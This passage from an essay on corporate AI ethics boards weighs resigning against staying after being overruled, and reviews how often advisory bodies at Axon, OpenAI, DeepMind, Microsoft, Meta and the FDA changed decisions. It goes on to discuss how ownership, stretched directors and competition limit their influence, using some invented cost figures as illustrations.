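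The former members kept arguing from outside. In January 2023 they published a report calling for accuracy and safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers, and a human decision behind every use of force. A charitable foundation that held Axon shares asked the other shareholders to vote to end the project. Axon argued against the proposal, estimating that police could have used a drone in place of lethal force in 57 percent of fatal shootings, but it did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. That September it said it had no Taser drone for sale but was still exploring the idea.

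One of the old ethics board's main achievements has also weakened since. The Associated Press reported in December 2025 that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list. Axon described this as early field research, not a product launch. Friedman was no longer an adviser and could only criticise the trial in the press.

The members' statement does not mention an appeal to Axon's directors or a threat to resign before the announcement. Either might have failed. But Axon paused the project quickly under pressure, so it might have delayed the announcement if nine members had told the directors beforehand that they would resign.

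### Google's external council

Google's external council of 2019 closed after a week, before it had given any advice the company could override, though it is often mentioned alongside Axon's ethics board. According to Schuett and colleagues, two of its eight appointments were controversial, and employees started petitions to remove those members. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly in protest at how Google had set up the council.

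The episode is better evidence about choosing members than about resigning. It also suggests that pressure from staff can make a company act very quickly, though here the staff opposed the advisory body.

### Leaving or staying to argue

The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to argue. Their objections carry weight partly because they could leave, but when leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

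Hirschman also described how dissenters who stay can lose influence. Officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in government partly because they hoped to prevent something worse. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose views were predictable and therefore easy to discount. An ethics board whose objections always fail can end up in the same position, making the company look careful without changing its decisions.

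The invented figures used earlier allow a rough comparison between resigning and staying. Delaying Tern 2 averts $300 million of harm on average, for a net gain of $150 million. Heeding every objection from the selective ethics board gains $2.25 billion over 100 decisions. Suppose that resigning would certainly win the delay, and that the members' replacements would contribute nothing afterwards. If the members expect to review 100 more decisions, staying is better if the directors will heed more than one objection in fifteen. If they expect to review only 20 more, the directors would have to heed more than one in three.

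The answer changes if the danger is much larger. If Tern 2 could do $10 billion of harm, the same delay would be worth $2.85 billion, more than the ethics board could gain from all 100 decisions. But resignation rarely makes a delay certain. Jan Leike, one of several senior staff who left OpenAI in May 2024, publicly criticised the company. Its leaders responded by publicly reaffirming their commitment to safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). A company can do that without changing its plans.

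### When directors believe a threat to resign

Threatening to resign may achieve more than resigning, because the members keep their seats if the threat works. The threat has to be believable, and the resignations have to cost the company more than giving way would. For example, a delay might cost the company $150 million and avert $300 million of harm on average. If the company would bear a fifth of that harm, the delay saves it $60 million, so giving way costs it $90 million overall. If the directors count only the company's losses, and the resignations would cost it $300 million in lost staff and customers, they should give way once they think there is more than a 30 percent chance that the members mean it. If the resignations would cost only $80 million, the threat should fail even if the directors are certain the members would resign. Directors who want the ethics board gone may welcome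 the resignations.

Directors are more likely to believe a threat to resign from people who can easily find other work and have little unvested stock, which they would lose by leaving. A threat from several members is also harder to dismiss. Only six of the ten members voted to object to Tern 2, so the chair cannot speak for all ten. The threat should name the act that would trigger it, such as releasing the agent without the outside evaluator's test, because a statement like "We will have to consider our positions" commits nobody to anything.

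A member who threatens to leave and then stays will probably not be believed again, and threatening to leave over every lost vote amounts to asking for a veto that the company never granted. The Axon members' distinction is a sensible guide. An advisory body should expect to lose some arguments, but it has a much stronger reason to leave if the company stops consulting it or gives it false information.

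Members who threaten to resign should do so privately and early, while the directors can still change the plan without embarrassment. If they leave, they should first hand over their open questions, test results and predictions to someone who will stay. If all ten left on 30 April, Tern 2 would be running on 3,000 customers' networks with nobody from the ethics board reading the logs.

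## How often such advice has changed decisions

Whether an ethics board's members should stay after the directors override them depends on how often the directors will heed them in future. No AI company seems to publish how often its directors follow such advice, and nobody outside the companies seems to have measured it. The available evidence is a handful of cases, mostly about other kinds of advisory body, and in several of them the company had other reasons to do what its advisers wanted.

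### ChatGPT's adult mode

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose outside members include psychologists and a former pediatrician. Some had already advised the company informally, and OpenAI says their comments helped it decide which parental controls to build first and shaped the tone of its messages to parents. It promised the council regular check-ins, but added that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make".

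Within hours, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. His staff had no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. There is no public account of him consulting the council first. OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

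OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members reportedly opposed it unanimously. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it meant to go ahead despite their concerns.

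In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode without setting a new date. It said it wanted to work on other products first, but insisted that the feature was still coming. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that a spokesperson had told the Journal the feature would produce smut rather than pornography. On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. It still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

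This decision is hard to credit to the council alone, because employees and investors also objected. Employees questioned whether erotica fitted the company's mission, and a senior employee left over it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026). Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that the investors' objections may have been decisive. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

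The product did not work well enough. Engineers had trained their models to avoid sexual content, and when they added such content to the training data, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. The Journal reported that the age-estimation software at times mistook minors for adults in about 12 percent of cases. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would give up to 12 million minors access. The Financial Times put the error rate at more than 10 percent, which OpenAI called normal for the industry.

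OpenAI might well have dropped adult mode even if the council had liked it, because it was cutting other consumer products too. In the same week, it closed Sora, its video generator, to concentrate on coding assistants and other tools for work. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI was also planning a "super app" built around ChatGPT.

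The best evidence for the council's influence is that OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, which is close to what the council had warned about in January. But staff had raised similar worries about compulsive use and the loss of real relationships, so the company could have got the reason from them.

The chance that the advice changed the outcome depends heavily on how strong the other pressures were. As a rough illustration, suppose those pressures alone gave adult mode an 80 percent chance of being shelved by the end of March, and the advice raised this to 90 percent. If the advice never made shelving less likely, the chance that the shelving depended on it is 10/90, or 11 percent. If the other pressures alone gave only a 40 percent chance and the advice still raised it to 90 percent, the figure is 50/90,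 or 56 percent. Outsiders can't tell which scenario is closer to the truth.

The council can safely be credited with objecting unanimously two months before the company stopped. It may also have influenced the decision through the press, since the Journal's report made its opposition public shortly beforehand. None of these accounts reports whether OpenAI's directors discussed the advice, so the case shows little about how to persuade directors.

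An internal ethics board might have done better than the council in January. Staff could measure the age-check errors and the failures in training, and a director could have asked to see the results. The council's warning about emotional dependence was a forecast, and OpenAI later answered that there wasn't yet enough "empirical evidence" on the subject.

### The delays at OpenAI's safety committee

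Zico Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 is clearer evidence of changed decisions. He said that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested a delay, that its requests for data had caused other delays, and that there had been no pushback when it used its authority.

Not For Private Gain, which criticizes OpenAI on most other points, accepts this testimony as evidence that OpenAI is keeping its promise to let the committee halt releases. Kolter's account of effective oversight helped OpenAI, whose conduct was at issue in the trial, but he gave it as a witness in court and included a specific number.

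The testimony omits most of the information needed to judge the committee's record. OpenAI has not said which models it delayed, for how long, or what changed during the delays. The number of releases the committee reviewed is not public either. Two formal delays in five releases would suggest a strict committee, while two in fifty might mean that the committee was lenient or that the company rarely brought it an unsafe model.

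Even a full record would be little help in judging an ethics board that can only advise, because the committee can halt a release. If management refuses its request for a delay, the committee can order one, so management gains nothing by refusing. The lack of pushback would therefore be expected even if the committee's arguments were poor. Management can refuse the same request from an ethics board without that power and launch on schedule.

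Because the committee can demand tests, a product team will probably run any it expects before the committee asks, so the number of formal requests may understate the committee's influence. An ethics board can't assume that it has this kind of influence, because a team facing advisers can wait to see whether they insist.

An ethics board can still cite the delays as precedent when an executive says that a leading AI company can't wait. The delays also suggest that the quickest way for an adviser to get one is to convince the people who can order it. At OpenAI, a staff member with a strong test result would do better to bring it to Kolter's committee than to argue with the product team for another month.

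### Committees at DeepMind and Microsoft

DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which helped decide how to release AlphaFold, is much more like an internal ethics board. DeepMind also consulted more than thirty outside experts about the release, in fields such as biosecurity and human rights, and then published AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes in a free public database.

AlphaFold is a good example of ethical review shaping a major release, but poor evidence that a review committee can stop one. DeepMind wanted scientists to use AlphaFold, and the free database brought the company great prestige. The committee seems to have helped management do what it already wanted to do. Nobody has published a list of the projects the committee opposed, if there were any.

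Eric Horvitz, the senior Microsoft researcher who helped lead the company's AETHER Committee, said in 2018 that Microsoft had given up significant sales because of the committee's recommendations. In other cases, he said, Microsoft made the sale but wrote limits on use into the contract, such as a ban on face recognition. These outcomes correspond to an ethics board opposing a sale and setting conditions on one.

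Horvitz didn't name the customers or say how much the sales were worth, and he was describing the success of his own committee. It is also unclear how much management wanted those sales. In 2019 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that the company had refused to supply facial recognition to a California police force for its cars and body cameras, because errors would mostly affect women and minorities. It isn't clear that AETHER prompted this refusal. A large company can give up a sale like that fairly easily, and bad publicity from a wrongful arrest might have cost more than the contract earned.

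Axon's outside ethics board also succeeded early on in keeping facial recognition out of the company's products. In each of these cases, the advisers were most successful when they asked the company to give up a customer or a feature rather than a strategy.

### The record of Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has by far the longest public record of any such body. Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond publicly, within 60 days, to each recommendation about its rules. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) states that 74 percent of its 317 recommendations since 2021 are "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does", so the figure combines three very different outcomes.

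The report also has a table of outcomes as of 18 August 2025. Its categories add up to 315 recommendations, so they don't quite match the headline. Starting with the strictest definition of success and loosening it step by step gives very different rates:

| What counts as success | Recommendations | Share of 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out in full | 60 | 19% |
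| The same, plus those shown to be partly carried out | 107 | 34% |
| The same, plus those Meta says it has done or already did, without published proof | 154 | 49% |
| The same, plus those on which Meta reports progress | 243 | 77% |

Meta declined, reframed or did not address the other 72. It will presumably carry out some of the 89 recommendations "in progress", since the number shown to be fully carried out had risen by 15 in a year. But the recommendations classed as "work Meta already does" are not evidence of influence, because they changed nothing.

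Other publications give different figures. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's report on its first five years, says that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the recommendations, which almost certainly includes work in progress. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), says more carefully that Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent "either whole or in part". The Board's home page, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), still gave 60 percent in September 2026, apparently from an older count. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* says that the company has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 percent of 326 recommendations. Exploring a recommendation doesn't always lead to adopting it, and the table from 2025 includes 12 that Meta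 explored and then declined.

Some of the changes were large. On the Oversight Board's advice, Meta began labelling content made or altered with AI in 2024. In 29 days that October, people viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook. Meta also relaxed a near-total ban on using the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", about people it considers dangerous. The daily number of posts that contained the word and got more than 50,000 views then rose by 19.5 percent. Events in the news could explain part of that rise, because the figure only compares posts before and after the change.

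Most of these recommendations concern how Meta writes and applies its rules. The company treats its larger strategic choices differently. In January 2025 it cut fact-checking and loosened its rules on contentious subjects such as immigration. Three months later, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for making these changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", according to Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Counting the recommendations carried out gives that overhaul no more weight than a small change to an appeals form.

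The next stage of the same policy may be a better test, because this time the advice has come while Meta is still testing Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. The trial covers 16 Latin American countries, where Meta may use the notes to replace professional fact-checkers. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported in September that the Oversight Board wants Meta to keep both.

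The Oversight Board says Meta has honoured its binding rulings on individual posts. By the strictest count, Meta has fully carried out about a fifth of the Board's non-binding recommendations. The company and the advisers are the same in both cases, so the gap suggests that legal power matters a great deal. But some of the gap must come from the size of the requests, since restoring one post is much easier than rewriting a rule for billions of users.

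On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board published an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The Board argued that an oversight body must have a diverse membership, must not work in isolation and must be independent of the companies it oversees, according to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026). An internal ethics board is by definition not independent of its company. Yoshino and Lemos would also require funding that the company can't take back, published decisions and some binding powers.

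These demands are reasonable for a body that is supposed to hold a company to account in public. But the Oversight Board has an interest in promoting its own design, because it has said it would like to work with other companies, and it concedes that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". An internal ethics board might get better access. It can also copy the rule that the company must answer each recommendation, which makes it possible to count Meta's responses.

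### How the US drug regulator treats its advisers

The Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States, often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on a difficult product, but it is free to disagree with them. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared committees' recommendations from 2008 to 2015 with the agency's later decisions and found that the agency followed the committees' advice 78 percent of the time. That is far above the share of recommendations that Meta has demonstrably carried out in full.

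In three quarters of the disagreements, the agency was more restrictive than its advisers, for example by refusing a product they would have approved. It was less restrictive in only about 5.5 percent of all cases. The second figure is the relevant one for an ethics board, because the board nearly always argues for caution and overruling it would usually mean being less restrictive.

Calculating an override rate from the 5.5 percent figure also requires knowing how often the committees advised caution. If three in ten recommendations were to refuse or restrict a product, the agency overrode 18 percent of those, but if one in ten was, it overrode 55 percent. Both are consistent with an overall agreement rate of 78 percent, so a company that reports following "most" of its ethics board's advice may still be overriding most of that board's objections.

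The agency's agreement with a committee doesn't prove that the committee influenced its decision, because the agency's own scientists study each product before the committee meets and would often have reached the same conclusion without it. The committees also vote in public, so the agency has to expect questions when it ignores a clear result.

Most importantly, the regulator's job is to protect patients, and unlike an AI company, it earns nothing when a product sells well. The 78 percent is therefore probably closer to an upper limit for an ethics board than to the rate it should expect.

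### The cases side by side

| Body | Type | Power | Request | Outcome | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Expert Council | Outside advisers | Advice only | Do not launch adult mode | OpenAI persisted, then shelved it about two months later | Staff, investors, lawsuits, faulty age checks, a change of product strategy |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Committee of directors | Can halt a release | Two formal delays, and more data on other models | Delays | Not public |
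| DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee | Internal committee | Reviews projects; no publicly known veto | Safe and beneficial release of AlphaFold | Free public database | Management already wanted wide use |
| Microsoft's AETHER Committee | Internal committee | Advice only | Refuse or restrict some sales | Some sales refused, others limited by contract | Risk of bad publicity |
| Meta's Oversight Board (recommendations only) | Outside body | Advice that Meta must answer publicly | Changes to content rules | 19% shown to be fully carried out, 34% including partial changes | Regulators, users, politics |
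| US drug regulator's committees | Outside experts | Advice only, usually by public vote | Approve, restrict or refuse a product | Regulator agreed 78% of the time | The regulator's own review and its duty to patients |

Only two of the six bodies are internal committees of staff, and neither has published a list of its refusals. The table also over-represents successes, because companies have good reason to announce that they followed their ethics committee's advice, while outsiders can't find the cases where a board was quietly overruled. Scandals partly offset this by publicising some failures, but few ordinary failures become scandals.

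In the earlier comparison of leaving and staying, Meta's strict rate of 19 percent would justify staying for members with 100 more decisions to review, but not for those with only 20. That rate is a poor guide to a decision about one's own job, though, because companies can usually accept a recommendation on content rules much more easily than a request to delay a flagship model.

### A yearly scorecard

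An ethics board can count its own cases, which is better than borrowing figures from Meta or the drug regulator. The first column of figures here covers an invented year at an AI company, and the second covers an invented later year in which the ethics board appears more successful.

| Measure | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Major decisions the company took | 40 | 40 |
| Referred to the ethics board | 30 | 16 |
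| Referred in time to change the plan | 24 | 10 |
| Objections | 6 | 2 |
| Objections the directors accepted | 3 | 2 |
| Overrides explained in writing | 2 of 3 | None to explain |
| **Acceptance rate** | **50%** | **100%** |
| **Share of major decisions reviewed in time** | **60%** | **25%** |

In year two, the ethics board changed two decisions instead of three, and 30 of the 40 went ahead without a timely review, up from 16. Yet the year would look very successful if the company reported only the acceptance rate. Management could produce this result by referring fewer plans or by referring them too late.

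A better summary multiplies the steps together. Suppose, as before, that the ethics board objects to 80 percent of the bad decisions it sees. Suppose also that directors accept good and bad objections equally often, and that the decisions it never sees in time are no worse than the others. Then

> share of bad decisions changed = share reviewed in time × share of bad ones contested × acceptance rate

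In year one this is 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50, or 24 percent. In year two it is 0.25 × 0.80 × 1.00, or 20 percent. Protection is therefore slightly worse in year two, even though the acceptance rate is 100 percent. If management withholds the plans it expects the ethics board to dislike, the true figure for year two is even lower.

The ethics board can also raise its acceptance rate by withholding objections it expects the directors to reject. If it had withheld the three they rejected in year one, its rate would have been 100 percent, but the company would have made the same decisions. The directors would also have missed three warnings, at least one of which might have been right.

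Asking for less also raises the acceptance rate, but it isn't always a mistake. In the earlier example, a condition averts half as much harm as a delay. An ethics board that wins three delays out of six has an acceptance rate of 50 percent, and one that wins six conditions out of six has a rate of 100 percent. If the plans are equally dangerous, both boards avert the same harm, but the conditions cost $120 million in total and the delays cost $450 million. Six accepted notes would also give a rate of 100 percent but avert very little harm. The scorecard should therefore list the grade of each request beside its result.

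A low acceptance rate may also mean that the objections were bad, as most of the anxious ethics board's objections are. An ethics board can't tell from the same year's scorecard whether they were. It has to go back to each override 12 months later and compare its written prediction with what happened, although a year without an accident doesn't prove that the risk was small.

The numbers are also too small to support much analysis. If the directors accept three objections out of six, their underlying acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent. A rise to four out of six the next year is almost no evidence of progress, even if a chief executive presents it that way. Figures pooled over several years are more informative, as long as the directors and the referral rules stay roughly the same.

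The number of explanations is easier to interpret because the model charter requires one for every override. Explaining only two of three overrides is a failure, however small the sample, and the ethics board should ask for the missing explanation before it argues about anything else. It should also check whether the other two address the evidence.

The total number of major decisions, here 40, is the hardest figure to get right. An ethics board can't count decisions that nobody told it about, so internal audit should compile the list from the directors' minutes, signed contracts and product launches. Management will want a narrow definition of "major", which raises the share referred to the ethics board. Using the referral triggers as the definition avoids arguing about it every year, but leaves out harmful plans that no trigger covers. Audit should add any decision that later caused a serious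 incident, even if it met no trigger at the time.

The scorecard needs another line for plans that management changed before the ethics board voted. Suppose management repaired four of the 24 plans after reading the ethics board's questions or a draft objection. The acceptance rate doesn't include those four because they never became objections, but adding them to the three accepted objections makes seven changed plans. Management may say it would have made the repairs anyway. The ethics board can test that by keeping a dated copy of the plan it first received and asking the engineers when they started the change.

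## Limits set by ownership, dependence and competition

An ethics board with a good charter, timely referrals and a persuasive objection can still fail if the directors are not free to act on the objection. Owners, employees or even a president may be able to reverse the directors' decision, and the company may lose too much business to a competitor if it is cautious.

### When directors cannot do without the chief executive

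Directors' smaller demands carry weight partly because directors can dismiss management. A chief executive who knows that the company could not withstand a dismissal can refuse a delay at little personal risk.

OpenAI's directors used this power on 17 November 2023, when they removed Sam Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the company's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The directors took him back within days, as Huamani and Madhani recall in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him then left the board, including Tasha McCauley. They had the legal authority to dismiss him, but much of an AI company's value lies in its staff, and directors can't do much with the company if those staff leave.

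Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, had a similar reversal three years later. CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after revelations of an affair with a businesswoman whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China. The company's chair then told investors that the directors did not intend to reinstate him. *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal* (Kahl, 2026) dates this to 17 November, and *Nvidia's Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move* (Martin, 2026) to the 18th. On 22 November, by Kahl's account, the directors voted unanimously to bring him back, and they announced it the next morning.

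Staff and investors had signed a petition for Huang's return, and President Trump had called for it too. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said afterwards. The shares opened 33 percent higher at $165.57, up from about $124, which was roughly 48 percent below their October peak. Huang's exit may not explain all of that fall, but directors who refused to bring him back would have had to defend it.

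The directors had ruled Huang out because his conduct broke the company's code. Kahl points out that they reinstated him without explaining why that conduct no longer mattered. NVIDIA announced that the directors were satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead" and that the government's input had removed any national security concern. An ethics board that gets a reply like this should send it back and ask the directors to address their original reason.

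Neither case began with an ethics board's objection, and reinstating the chief executive may have been the least bad choice in both. Kahl concedes this for Nvidia, but blames the directors for having no credible alternative to offer investors. Dismissal is the hardest test of directors' power. Thousands of employees might resign if a popular founder were dismissed, but few would resign over a sixty-day delay to Tern 2. An ethics board can therefore win conditions from directors who could never replace the chief executive, as long as its request doesn't become a vote of confidence in the chief executive. The directors can improve their position by keeping a successor ready. *Nvidia shows what happens when a board forgets its job* (Patel, 2026) counts succession planning among their core duties.

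### Who controls Anthropic

Owners can limit the directors less visibly, through the right to choose them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes how that right is divided between a trust and the founders.

| Share class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters |
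| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no vote on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

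The founders keep their 50.1 percent of the vote however much of their stock they give away. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of class A holders. They lose this voting power once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Bypassing the directors to appeal to the public shareholders would be nearly pointless, since Anthropic warns these shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

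The trust is a better place to appeal. It has seats for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Four seats were filled in October 2026, one of them by Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. The trustees can choose and remove most of the directors, and Anthropic has said they also advise the directors and the leadership.

Anthropic's filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the filing unless it means that the trust can threaten to remove directors. That threat could work over months, but it would probably come too late for a release planned for next week unless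 the trustees were willing to replace directors within days.

The trust can also lose its majority through a single vacancy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company's seven director seats as they stood in early October. The trust was entitled to fill four, but one of those was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, and so would have made the decision if the directors had split along those lines over an objection.

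Critics have long asked whether investors could abolish the trust. The 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or end it, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter and presumed it was in the trust agreement, which was not public. All three accounts predate the October filing, so the terms may have changed. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions even if the trust lost its special share.

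Concentrated control can help an ethics board as well as hinder it. Founders who want to delay a model can do so without being outvoted by shareholders, but only the directors and the trust can stop them if they want to hurry. Investors can still sell, and Patel reports that Anthropic's stock lost nearly a third of its opening value within days of its debut before recovering two weeks later. Employees who own shares notice a fall like that, and directors presumably do too.

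OpenAI's structure may also change. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Safety and Security Committee's contractual rights will survive a public share sale, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. A critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the Attorneys General to loosen the 2025 agreement if the company's structure lowered the share price. That is speculation, but an ethics board that relies on the committee should ask to see the terms before the sale.

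### Directors without time or staff

Directors with full legal power may still be unable to check what management tells them. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 29 weeks of full-time work, so a part-time director has to rely on someone else's summary.

OpenAI's committee has no publicly known staff to help with this. Not For Private Gain notes that by September 2026 the nonprofit had hired people for its grantmaking and general operations, but still had no chief executive. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who had recently joined both boards, run companies that are OpenAI customers, which may create conflicts of interest and competing demands on their time. Anthropic's directors have a safety and risk committee, but KSL names only two members, one of whom, Vas Narasimhan, also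 runs the drug company Novartis.

OpenAI may have given its committee undisclosed help, and the committee has delayed releases with the resources it has. Christiano's arrival in September also added a member with technical expertise. An internal ethics board can provide some of the missing help by reading the logs and giving the directors a short summary with the originals attached. But directors who can't check management's summary can't check the ethics board's either, so they would have to decide which group of employees to trust.

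A better remedy is staff who answer to the committee. Nvidia's directors recently formed a committee on national security and export controls, made up only of independent directors. It is hiring its own lawyers, who will bring in security experts. At an AI company, three analysts at $500,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, or 1 percent of the assumed cost of delaying Tern 2 once. Management would have little reason to object to that cost, but it may not want to give the analysts access.

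### A company can reorganise its critics

An ethics board depends on the company for its members' pay, its information and its existence. The company can weaken the board unintentionally by reassigning staff.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI disputes the report. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

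Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biology and cyber. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The change came weeks after the Hugging Face attack and ahead of an expected share sale, but the timing doesn't establish a motive. In the original article, Constantin argued that no single team now had an overview of all these subjects. OpenAI could answer that Jain has one, and specialists who sit close to the engineers may notice more. The practical problem for an ethics board is that when a danger spans two subjects, such as a model using its hacking skill to speed up its own development, each subject's leader might treat it as the other's responsibility.

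OpenAI also lost its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, in late July, less than a year after she joined. She was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, and it had not named a replacement when the news came out in August (Kanchwala, 2026, *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?*). The Irish Times, in *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up* (2026), described her departure as one of several high-profile exits in recent weeks. Neither account gives her reasons, which may have been private.

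IT之家's *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年* (2026, in Chinese) reports OpenAI's reply that no single person or team is responsible for AI ethics there, because several research teams build it into the models. This lets an engineer fix a problem months before a committee would see it, but an engineer who considers ethics while building a product is unlikely to ask the directors to cancel it. A company that relies on one ethicist, however, loses that expertise when that person resigns.

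Pay creates a subtler dependence. Suppose a member of the ethics board owns $2 million of company stock, and news of a delay would reduce the share price by 5 percent. Voting for the delay would cost that member $100,000 on paper. An objection from employees who would lose money by it is therefore more credible to the directors than the same objection from people with nothing at stake, but those employees' silence is less reassuring.

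No charter can remove this dependence. The dismissals of October 2026 showed this by ending three safety employees' access at once, whichever side was right about the cause. A charter should still make the dependence visible by requiring a referral whenever a reorganisation moves or splits a safety reviewer's task, so that the ethics board can ask who will do the work afterwards. Management may reasonably reply that it can't run a company if every new reporting line needs a review, but a one-page notice would be enough for most changes.

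### The price of waiting alone

Competition affects even directors who have time, staff and secure seats. In the Tern 2 example, a delay costs $150 million. Suppose $110 million of that is from losing customers to a rival. If the rival also waited, the delay would cost only $40 million, and the chance of harm needed to justify the delay would fall from 25 percent to about 7 percent.

The difference is greater for directors who count only the fifth of the harm that the company bears. Because they ignore the rest, no probability of harm could persuade them to delay alone. If the rival also waits, the threshold is 40/120, or 33 percent. The selective ethics board's objections are right 47 percent of the time, so an objection is enough to justify delay. But an ethics board can't arrange a joint delay, because it has no authority over the rival, and companies that privately agree to hold back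 products may break competition law. A joint delay therefore usually requires government involvement, or at least a public commitment that rivals can see and match.

Companies can show restraint despite competition, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

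The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller experiments would continue during the delay, and other companies would keep working. The delay may still be useful, because six weeks of security work may protect the next model even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. But the estimate suggests that one company acting alone can improve its own conduct far more than it can slow the field.

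In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of several AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They addressed a government instead of their own directors, probably because they thought no company could do this alone.

Both examples are encouraging for anyone who argues for caution inside an AI company, but they aren't evidence that ethics boards work, because no public account says that an ethics board proposed the delay or organised the letter. The delay came from an executive with the power to order it, who could usually end it too. The letter came from employees whom companies badly need, which gave them the same kind of power that brought Altman back in 2023. An ethics board that wants a delay may do best to find an executive who already favours one and supply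 the test results and the conditions for ending the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) expects the pressure for profits after a public listing to test the company's commitment, so written conditions will be more reliable than a shared preference for caution.

### Ethics washing

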